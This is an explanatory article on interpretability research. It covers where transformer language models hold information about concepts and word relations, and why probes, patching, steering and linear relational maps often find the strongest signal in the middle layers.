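# Where large language models hold information about concepts and relations, and why the middle layers often carry the strongest signal

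## Layers, the residual stream and what a strong signal means

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the model can record. Researchers can often use these activations to work out what a text is about, whether a statement in it is true, or how two things it mentions are related.

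Many studies find that information about concepts and relations is easiest to recover near a model's middle layers. This is a little surprising, because the model's prediction comes out of the last layer. The best depth also varies with the measurement, the position in the text, the kind of relation and the model. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models, and some arises because researchers use "signal" for at least three different measurements.

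### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. The vector is a list of numbers, 2,304 of them in Gemma 2 2B. Each layer then updates every token's vector in two steps. The attention sublayer moves information between positions: for each token it computes a weighted mixture of material from that token and the ones before it. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Both add to it, so that the update at layer l, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write it, is

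h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention sublayer and m(l) the output of the MLP sublayer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector of the last token by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

Writing the update out for all L layers gives

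h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

so the vector is a running sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers have added since. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for this sum. If layer 4 adds some vector v, then v is still one of the terms at layer 20, and it stays recoverable unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it. With thousands of dimensions available, layers can also keep out of each other's way by writing along different directions. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes such channels in two language models, where early layers write a feature into a handful of dimensions and later layers take it from there.

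Information in the residual stream persists by default, but later layers can cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that read a piece of information and write out its negative, which frees the space it took up. More recently, *Stories in Space* (2026) added a direction for happiness to the stream at a single layer, and the effect disappeared within a few layers. When the direction was added over a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

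### Two positions, and a common scale for depth

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT models reliably continue with "Seattle". Two positions in this prompt matter more than the others.

One is the last subject token, at the end of "Needle". Tokens receive information only from themselves and from earlier tokens, so this is the first position where the model can combine the whole name. At "Space", it cannot yet distinguish the Space Needle from the Space Shuttle. The other is the final position, "of", because the model computes the next token from the vector there. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found that, in GPT-2 and GPT-J, the vector at the last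 subject token accumulates attributes of the subject: for "Iron Man", the tokens it promotes include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". It also found that the final position receives information about the relation first, and information about the subject only afterwards, through attention in the middle and upper layers.

At a given layer, "Seattle" may be easy to recover at the token "Needle" and missing at "of", so a result that gives the layer but not the token position is incomplete. Some studies average the vectors over all tokens, which mixes the positions together. The average sometimes includes a first token with massive activations, which are values thousands of times larger than typical ones.

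Layer numbers are also hard to compare across models of different depths. Layer 20 is near the top of a 26-layer model but below the middle of a 48-layer one. Relative depth solves this by expressing a layer's position as a percentage of the stack. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) counts layers from zero and divides by L − 1, where L is the number of layers, so the first layer is at 0% and the last at 100%. Others divide by L. For layer 14 of 32, the two conventions give 45% and 44%, a difference too small to matter for most comparisons. The middle layers are those from roughly 25% to 75%, or about layers 8 to 24 in a 32-layer model.

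### Probes and what they measure

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's activations. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model and records the vector at one layer and one position. They then train the probe on those vectors and test it on texts held out of the training. The model's weights stay frozen. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Most probes are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. If a linear probe succeeds on held-out texts, the property is linearly decodable at that layer. Researchers use linear probes because a weighted sum can do little computing of its own, so the probe's success is evidence of how the model has arranged the information.

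Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced layer-by-layer probing in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Odonnat and colleagues point out that such networks learn a single task. Training pushes the last layer to separate the same classes the probes predict, whereas language models are not trained to classify, say, sentiment.

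The method then spread through language research, where it flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its best-known result from that period concerns BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that the steps of traditional language processing appear in order from BERT's earlier layers to its later ones: parts of speech, then phrase structure and grammatical dependencies, then who did what to whom, then which expressions refer to the same thing. The steps came in much the same order, and at similar relative depths, in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions. Information about grammar tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly all of them.

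Alain and Bengio also noticed something odd about their rising curve. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below, and a theorem known as the data-processing inequality applies to any such chain. If Y depends only on X, and Z only on Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let X be the input text, Y all the token vectors at layer 10 and Z all the token vectors at layer 20. Then layer 20 cannot contain more information about the text than layer 10 does. (A single position can gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions. The limit applies to the whole set.) Yet probes did better at deeper layers.

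Probes measure how accessible information is, which can rise even as the amount of information stays the same or falls. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The printout contains everything in the picture but is useless to someone who must recognize the lion in time to run.

Facts work the same way, even though "Seattle" appears nowhere in the prompt and has to come from the weights. Because the weights are fixed, the name "Space Needle" determines what the model computes from it, so a large enough lookup table applied to the bottom layer would return "Seattle". Later layers put the answer into a form that a much simpler map can extract.

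Transformers also normally preserve the information in their input from layer to layer. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard conditions different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts that shared a vector, and they wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the token vectors at one layer. The proof does not cover quantised models, which round their numbers coarsely. Where it does apply, a probe curve that falls in the upper layers means that the text's sentiment or topic has become harder to extract with that kind of probe, not that the model has erased it.

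### The logit lens and activation patching

The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the vector from a middle layer by the model's own output matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of next tokens at that depth. This is a narrower test than a probe, since it detects information only if it is already in the format that the last layer uses. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested the lens on Gemma 2 2B with prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The lens never produced the right continuation before layer 18. A small nonlinear network, trained to adjust the vector before it reached the output matrix, was right more than 90% of the time at layer 5. It is hard to tell from these results at which layer the model first has the answer, because the network may itself have learned some of the pairings, such as "Wednesday" with "Thursday".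 *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributed part of the trouble to features changing their format from layer to layer.

Activation patching changes the model's computation, whereas probes and lenses only observe it. A researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", records the vector at one layer and position, and copies it into the same place in a run about the Space Needle. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, the copied vector held information that the later layers use. Meng and colleagues devised a version called causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores activations from a clean run.

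### Three meanings of "strongest signal"

A layer's signal can be called the strongest in three senses: a probe decodes the property best there, the information there affects the output most, or interventions work best there. An intervention might add a chosen direction to the residual stream, which researchers call steering, or edit the layer's weights. The researcher decides what to write in an intervention, whereas patching copies activations from another run and can carry over only what that run had computed by that depth.

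Take an invented 12-layer model and measure everything at the last subject token of the Space Needle prompt. The numbers below are made up.

| | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the city | 55% | 80% | 95% |
| Rise in the probability of "Paris" after patching from the Eiffel Tower run | 20 points | 70 points | 5 points |
| Questions about the Needle's city, country and language that the model answers as if it stood in Paris, after steering | 75% | 50% | 5% |

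Suppose attention copies the city to the final position in layers 7 and 8. The vector at "Needle" holds the city most clearly at layer 9, but no later layer uses it. Patching works best at layer 6, just before the copying. It does little at layer 3, because the vector at "Tower" has gathered hardly anything from "Eiffel" yet. Steering doesn't depend on what the vector has gathered, and it works best at layer 3 because more layers remain to build the matching country and language on top of the new city. The best layers for reading the city, patching and steering are therefore at 75%, 50% and 25% relative depth, so three papers could each report that the middle layers carry the strongest signal, with "signal" referring to something different in each.

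Real models show similar gaps between the information they hold and the answers they give. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model named the wrong candidate, a linear probe on the last layer still picked the right one 73.9% of the time. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in the middle layers of vision transformers that count objects, where the object tokens influenced the count even though probes could barely decode it from them. In the final layers, probes could easily decode the count from those tokens, but patching them had no effect.

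*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares probing and steering in Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. Sadeghi and Becker scored probes by how often a true answer outranks a false one, with 0.5 as chance. The scores were nearly the same at layer 10 (0.946) and layer 28 (0.937). They also steered the model by pushing the residual stream from the average false answer towards the average true one, by a tenth of the vector's length. This increased the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring alternative by 0.455 on a logarithmic scale at layer 10, but by only 0.011 at layer 28.

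Sentiment shows a different pattern in the same model, where a push towards positive reviews had an effect of 0.300 at layer 10 and 1.135 at layer 28. The measure probably explains part of this difference. The sentiment test looks only at the next word after "Overall, the experience was", and a push in a late layer can directly make words like "great" more likely. Billa also scored a single next word, and found that steering factual answers in Gemma 2 2B worked only in late layers.

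*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, a 28-layer model that handles text, sound and images. Probes worked best at the last layer, but adding a direction for joy there had no more effect than adding a random direction. The paper's headline 26-fold gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares steering at the last layer with steering at four earlier layers at once. Steering at layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of steering at the last layer, with a margin of error that just reaches zero.

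The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a common practice of ranking layers with probes and then testing the best few by intervention. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this would have started the search at a layer where steering has no effect. It would have worked tolerably well in Llama, where the probes for truthfulness and sentiment both peak at layer 14, and steering there achieves about three quarters of the best effect Sadeghi and Becker found at any layer.

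## Classifiers trained on each layer to detect concepts and word relations

A probe for a relation, such as the one between "dog" and "animal", has to pick up something about two words together, whereas sentiment and truthfulness are properties of a single text. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained relation probes on every layer of three models: Pythia-70M (6 layers), GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). They studied hypernymy (a more general word, as "animal" is for "dog"), hyponymy (a more specific word, as "beagle" is for "dog"), synonymy (happy, joyful) and antonymy (happy, sad).

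The pairs come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links the groups. Diera and Scherp drew 1,000 pairs for each relation and 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into three neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B", for a total of 15,000 texts. They averaged each text's token vectors and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They excluded all inflected forms of the test words from the training pairs.

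The table gives the share of each relation's test pairs that the probe labelled correctly, first averaged over all layers and then at the best layer.

| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| Hyponymy | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| Synonymy | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
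| Unrelated | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

Antonymy is the easiest relation to detect in all three models. Diera and Scherp call synonymy the hardest, which is true of the two smaller models. In Llama, synonymy has a higher average score than hypernymy, and at their best layers their scores differ by 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.03 on each.

The result for antonymy is striking because antonyms such as "happy" and "sad" appear in the same kinds of sentence, which makes their vectors similar. Diera and Scherp found that the angle between two words' vectors was nearly the same for synonym pairs as for antonym pairs in the middle layers. The probes could still distinguish them, so the difference must lie in particular directions that hardly affect the overall angle. Spelling may also help the probes. WordNet lists "unable" as the antonym of "able", and a probe can learn that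 a prefix like "un-" goes with antonyms even if the test words are kept out of training.

### How strong the evidence for a middle peak is

Diera and Scherp conclude that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers. They rely partly on the centre of mass, which is the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

C = Σ l·a(l) / Σ a(l)

Here a(l) is the probe's accuracy at layer l, with layers numbered from 0. Dividing C by L − 1 gives a relative depth between 0 and 1, which was near 0.5 for every relation in every model.

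It could hardly have come out anywhere else. Suppose a model has five layers, and consider four invented accuracy profiles:

| Profile | Accuracy at layers 0 to 4 | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Peak in the middle | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Dip in the middle | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Steady rise | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.57 |

For the rising profile, the weighted sum is 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.9 = 8.0. The accuracies add up to 3.5, so C is 2.29, and dividing by 4 gives 0.57. The last layer is the most accurate, but the centre of mass is still close to the middle because even the worst layer has an accuracy of 0.5, which gives it more than half the weight of the best. Subtracting 0.5 from all five accuracies first would give 0.75. Symmetrical profiles always score 0.50, whether they have a peak in the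 middle, a dip or neither, so a centre of mass near 0.5 is weak evidence for a middle peak.

The gap between the best layer and the average layer is more informative. In Diera and Scherp's results, it ranges from 0.02 for synonymy in Llama to 0.09 for hypernymy in the same model. A synonymy probe on a randomly chosen layer of Llama would do almost as well as one on the best layer. Part of the gap is sampling error, which would put one layer on top even if all 32 were equally good. When Diera and Scherp resampled the test pairs, the best layer varied over a wide range of depths. It also changed from relation to relation and from model to model, in no consistent order. Their data fit a signal spread through most of the layers better than one concentrated in the middle.

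Changing the wording made a bigger difference. Diera and Scherp tested their Llama probes, trained on the three original sentences, on "A occurs with B". Average accuracy over layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, while accuracy at the best layers rose from 0.84 to 0.92. This may mean that a few layers represent the relation in a way that carries over to new wording and most do not. The rise could also come from computing accuracy separately for each relation. If the new wording made one layer's probe predict "antonym" almost every time, that layer would score close to 1 on antonyms, and a few such layers, each with a probe that mostly predicts a different relation, could produce the 0.92.

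In other tests of word meaning, the signal peaks earlier. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu et al. (2024) probed Llama 2 on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and found the strongest signal around layers 6 to 8 of 32. That is about 19% to 25% of the way through the model, at the lower edge of the middle layers or just below it.

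### Sublayers and sparse features

Diera and Scherp also probed the output of each attention and MLP sublayer separately. The residual stream after the layer usually gave the best accuracy, which is unsurprising because it includes the outputs of all earlier layers. MLP outputs did modestly better than attention outputs in Llama, but the two performed mostly the same in the other two models, which are smaller. In those smaller models, attention outputs beat the residual stream for hyponymy.

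Diera and Scherp used sparse autoencoders to test whether a small part of the vector carries a relation. These networks rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary of 32,768. For each relation in Llama, they selected the 256 features with the largest weights in a probe and added them to unrelated pairs. This raised the share that the probe assigned to the relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Setting the features to zero in genuine pairs changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect for 24% of synonym pairs and 62% of antonym pairs. The same interventions had little effect in GPT-2, where the figures were at most 9 points and 14%.

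All these tests measure the probe's output. Diera and Scherp did not measure whether Llama's own next word changed, and they do not claim that it would. They also chose the features by their weight in the probe, and changing a probe's most heavily weighted inputs is an effective way to change its output. As a control, they changed the same number of random features, which had less than a tenth of the effect, but most random features have little weight in the probe.

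### Words from separate sentences

Both words of a pair appear in the same sentence in Diera and Scherp's texts, so the model's attention sublayers can compare them before the probe does. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, took the two words from different sentences and left the comparison entirely to the probe. Their probe is bilinear, which means that it gives each candidate relation r a score of the form

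score(r) = wᵀ M(r) v

where w and v are the vectors of the two words and M(r) is a matrix that the probe learns for that relation. The matrix turns the first word's vector into a direction, and the score measures how far the second word's vector reaches along it. The relation with the highest score is the prediction. M(r) does not have to be symmetric, so swapping the words can change the answer, as it should for "dog" and "animal". (Studies of linear maps ask for more: they try to compute the second word's vector from the first.)

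Cao and colleagues used nouns from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the WordNet meaning of each word. They added holonymy (from part to whole) and meronymy (from whole to part) to the four relations above. They trained and tested the probes on 2.7 million triplets, each made up of two words and the relation between them, again with no shared words between training and test. They used another 6.9 million triplets only for testing. These link words through several steps, as "robin" is linked to "animal" through "bird". They also trained the probes on random vectors to measure how well they could score from the frequencies of the relations alone, and subtracted that score.

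The scores below are F1 scores after this subtraction. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. FastText is an older method that gives every word one fixed vector, regardless of context.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Hyponymy | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Holonymy | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Meronymy | 0.21 | 0.12 |
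| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Llama clearly beats fastText on the four asymmetric relations, where the order of the words matters, but not on the two symmetric ones, synonymy and antonymy. Cao and colleagues suggest that language models learn both which words can replace each other in a context and which words occur together. They think this combination helps most with asymmetric relations. It helps less with synonymy because words that merely belong to the same topic also share contexts, and less with antonymy because antonymy depends heavily on the particular words, which fixed vectors already capture well.

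The amount of data could also explain part of the pattern, but not all of it. The antonym pairs cover only 137 distinct pairs of meanings, compared with 3,571 for hypernymy, so the probe had few examples to generalize from. But the probe scored best on holonymy, which has only 353 pairs of meanings, and worst on synonymy, which has 1,637.

The two studies got very different results for antonymy in the same Llama model. Diera and Scherp found it the easiest relation to detect, with an accuracy of 0.98 at the best layer, while Cao and colleagues found it one of the two hardest. Their scores are on different scales, but that can't explain the reversed order. Diera and Scherp gave the model both words in the same sentence, included verbs and adjectives, and used equal numbers of each relation. Cao and colleagues used only nouns, and antonyms made up under 4% of their triplets. If the shared sentence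 explains the difference, then Llama identifies two words as opposites when it processes them together, and the vector of each word alone contains much less of that information.

Both studies found that probes capture the direction of a relation poorly. Diera and Scherp reversed the order of the words in each pair and changed the correct label to match. At Llama's best layer, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.65 on pairs originally labeled as hyponyms, but only from 0.88 to 0.81 on those originally labeled as hypernyms. Cao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the probe got it right in both orders. Llama scored 0.18 above the random baseline on hypernymy and 0.07 above it on holonymy. Its scores on indirect pairs declined as the number of steps grew, and for hypernyms nine steps apart they were no better than the baseline.

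These results show more about which relations a probe can recover than about which layers it can recover them from. They come from the final layer, where probes for several other properties perform worse than they do at earlier layers. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues repeat the test on four depth bands, averaging the outputs of the layers within each. Each band in Llama covers eight layers, so the test can't distinguish a peak at 30% relative depth from one at 45%.

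### Concepts with several peaks

Finding a concept does not require training a classifier. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, compares the average vectors of two groups of texts, such as credible and non-credible statements. The line from one average to the other is the difference-of-means direction, the same kind of direction that Sadeghi and Becker used for steering. At each layer, Henry computes the separation

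S(l) = |μ₁(l) − μ₂(l)| / s(l)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two average vectors and s is the typical distance between a text's vector and the average of its own group. A separation of 1 means that the groups lie as far apart as their members typically lie from the centre. Separation is easy to compute but can mislead. A few dimensions with very large values can inflate s and hide a difference that a trained probe would find.

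Henry measured seven concepts (credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence) at the last token of each text in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, five of the seven reached their highest separation between 44% and 52% relative depth, while negation peaked at 27% and credibility at 94%. This is fairly good evidence that the middle layers often carry the strongest signal, though it comes from only one model.

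Many of the curves have more than one peak. In OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the separation for causation peaks at layers 4 and 23. Henry cuts each curve at the low points between peaks and calls the segments concept allocation zones. He reported an average of 3.4 zones per concept and model in the first version of the paper, from May 2026, and corrected this to 2.20 in the August version.

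Even the corrected figure depends on what counts as a peak. Henry includes any bump at least 0.5% as high as the top of the curve, which gives 10 peaks for the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL. A threshold of 10% gives 7, one for each concept. The location of the peaks also depends on the example texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the original examples, and when Henry replaced them for four models with examples from 14 different generators, the peaks moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth, or between four and five layers in a 48-layer model.

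When a concept has two clear peaks, the directions at the shallow and deep peaks are only partly similar. Their average cosine similarity is 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.02 for random ones. To test whether the shallow peak reflects telltale words and the deep peak reflects the meaning of the whole sentence, Henry compared both directions with the vectors of words like "reliable" and "dubious", and found almost no similarity at either depth.

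Henry also removed a concept's direction from the residual stream and measured how much separation remained. Removing the direction for temporal order in Pythia-1.4B reduced separation by 46.5% at the shallow peak and 77.5% at the deep one. In a follow-up covering 28 models, removal at even the faintest peaks passed a threshold of 20 percentage points in 98% of cases, compared with 28% at layers far from any peak.

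The comparison is partly circular, as Henry acknowledges. Separation is the distance between two averages, and the intervention removes that distance, so it must succeed at the layer where it is applied. Only the part of the effect that reaches the final layer is evidence. Layers with high separation also have more separation to remove than layers chosen for being far from a peak. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry's companion paper, reports that removing the concept's direction had a median effect about 2,500 times as large as removing a random direction. This rules out general damage to the vector as the explanation, but the test is weak because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions hardly overlaps with any other.

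A pilot test avoided the circularity by measuring the models' next-word predictions, and removing the direction at a peak had no more effect than removing it at a comparable layer elsewhere. Before the analysis, Henry published seven predictions, including that removal would work best in the middle of a zone. The August version confirms none of them. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, removal worked about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed.

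### What a probe can fake

A probe can score well by learning something simpler than the property it is meant to detect. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) showed this for hypernymy in BERT in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*. Their probe received the vectors of two words and had to decide whether the second was a hypernym of the first, as "building" is of "skyscraper" but "vehicle" is not. When the hypernyms had appeared in training and only the more specific words were new, the probe was right 92.8% of the time. When both words were new, it was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 58.2% with fixed word vectors.

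The data contained only nine general categories, among them birds, vehicles and tools. A probe that has seen all nine can learn to recognize each one without learning anything about hypernymy in general. A version that saw only the hypernym was right 48% of the time, so the probe had not simply learned which words are hypernyms. Diera and Scherp, and Cao and colleagues, tested on pairs in which neither word had appeared in training, so their probes could not rely on recognizing categories they had already seen.

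Many probing studies cannot separate words in this way. Someone who wants to know whether a model marks nouns and verbs will have "the" and "house" in both halves of the data. For such cases Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the probe to predict it. Random tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

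selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model that is not a transformer. A linear probe for parts of speech had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have memorized nearly all of its answers.

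The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which gives a probe that memorizes an advantage there.

Large language models show a similar pattern across layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes identify the input token most easily in the earliest layers, less easily in the middle, and somewhat more easily again later on. Memorization of words is therefore most likely to inflate probe scores in the early layers. If a study uses the same words in training and testing and reports only accuracy, correcting for memorization would tend to move the best-scoring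 layer towards the middle.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for looking too little like language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule to reach its accuracy gets a worse score than one that finds the pattern quickly.

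High selectivity shows that a probe did not get its score by memorizing a label for each word. Barez and colleagues also read it as a sign that the model genuinely represents the property, but the probe may be using other shortcuts, or the model may contain the information without using it. A random-tag control task would add nothing to Diera and Scherp's study, because the training and test sets share no words and a probe that had memorized the tags would do no better than chance. A more useful control would compare antonyms like "able" and "unable" with pairs that share the prefix but are not opposites, to test whether the probe is only detecting the prefix.

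*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into a run without that reasoning will produce the right answer. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so position predicts the labels as well as before, but nothing else in the activations does. All 50 main probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

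## Linear maps from a subject to its attribute, layer by layer

The relation probes described so far receive two words and have to name the relation between them. The task can also run the other way: fix the relation, take only the subject's vector, and compute the object from it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried this with a matrix and a constant:

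o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the vector at the last subject token after some chosen layer, and o is the vector at the final position after the last layer. Each relation has its own W and b. Given the vector for "Miles Davis", the map for "plays the instrument" should return a vector that the output matrix turns into "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues call such a map a linear relational embedding, after a 2001 method by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton. A relation has relational linearity if such a map works for it.

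### Deriving the map

The model gets from s to o through all its remaining layers, and those layers are not linear. Call this computation F(s), with the rest of the prompt held fixed. Near any one subject s₀, calculus gives a linear approximation:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. Multiplying out gives W = J and b = F(s₀) − J s₀. The approximation is only guaranteed near s₀, but if F is nearly linear across all the subjects of a relation, the same W and b work for all of them. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples. Unlike a probe, the map is not trained, so it cannot learn a relation that the model does not compute.

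As a toy example, suppose the model computes o = F(x, y) = (x², 2y), where the first entry of o is the score for "trumpet" and the second is the score for "guitar". The Jacobian at (x, y) then multiplies the first entry of an input vector by 2x and the second by 2.

| Example subject | s | F(s) | Model's answer | J multiplies the entries by | F(s) − J s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | guitar | 2 and 2 | (−1, 0) |
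| B | (3, 0) | (9, 0) | trumpet | 6 and 2 | (−9, 0) |

Averaging the two examples gives a W that multiplies the first entry by 4 and the second by 2, and b = (−5, 0), so the map is (4x − 5, 2y). For a new subject C at (2, 1), the model computes (4, 2) and the map gives (3, 2), and both outputs correspond to "trumpet". For D at (2, 1.75), the model computes (4, 3.5), which is still "trumpet", but the map gives (3, 3.5), which is "guitar". The map's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which it gives the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer is correct. Here it is 50%.

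Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the map to change the model's answers. Making the model answer "guitar" for C starts with the difference between A's output and C's, (1, 4) − (4, 2) = (−3, 2). Dividing the entries by 4 and 2 undoes W and gives (−0.75, 1). Adding this to C moves it to (1.25, 2), from which the model computes (1.56, 4) and answers "guitar". The map's causality score is the share of such edits that succeed. In a real model, W scales many directions by nearly zero, and dividing by such small values would amplify noise enough to overwhelm the edit, so they inverted only the strongest directions.

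### Which relations the map fits

They tested 47 relations on GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, using only facts that the model itself completed correctly. In 48% of the relations the map agreed with the model for a majority of subjects. The results varied enormously:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality | Layer read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 0.98 | 0.94 | 10 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.99 | 3 |
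| Athlete to sport | 0.76 | 0.94 | 6 |
| Country to currency | 0.58 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Company to headquarters | 0.21 | 0.49 | 6 |
| Person to father | 0.07 | 0.28 | 8 |
| Company to CEO | 0.06 | 0.31 | 6 |

GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method at any layer matched more than 6% of its answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model has too many possible names to encode linearly in one layer and uses a more complicated procedure over several. Relations ranked similarly in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 13B, with rank correlations to GPT-J of 0.85 and 0.71.

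The averaged Jacobian was too small, and multiplying W by 2.25 to compensate raised average faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59. With W set to zero, which leaves only the constant b, the map still agreed with the model 17% of the time. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that the map and the model can agree because both keep giving the same default answer. In its tests, the maps beat a most-common-answer baseline by 0.329 to 0.365, so defaults account for only some of the agreement.

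The constant b matters more for some relations than for others. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) dropped it and kept only W s. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, faithfulness in GPT-J was 90% without the constant and 95% with it. On other relations, it was 40% without the constant and 61% with it. The difference was especially large for the colours of things. In Llama 7B, tested in several languages, W s scored 19% on this relation and the full map scored 70%. Adding b to the subject's vector, without the matrix, scored 45%.

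### Why faithfulness falls in later layers

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the map as a replacement for every layer between the one where s is read and the output. For the sport an athlete plays, faithfulness in GPT-J was high from layer 7 to layer 17 (26% to 63% relative depth) and then fell sharply, even though reading s later leaves fewer layers to replace, which should make the map's task easier.

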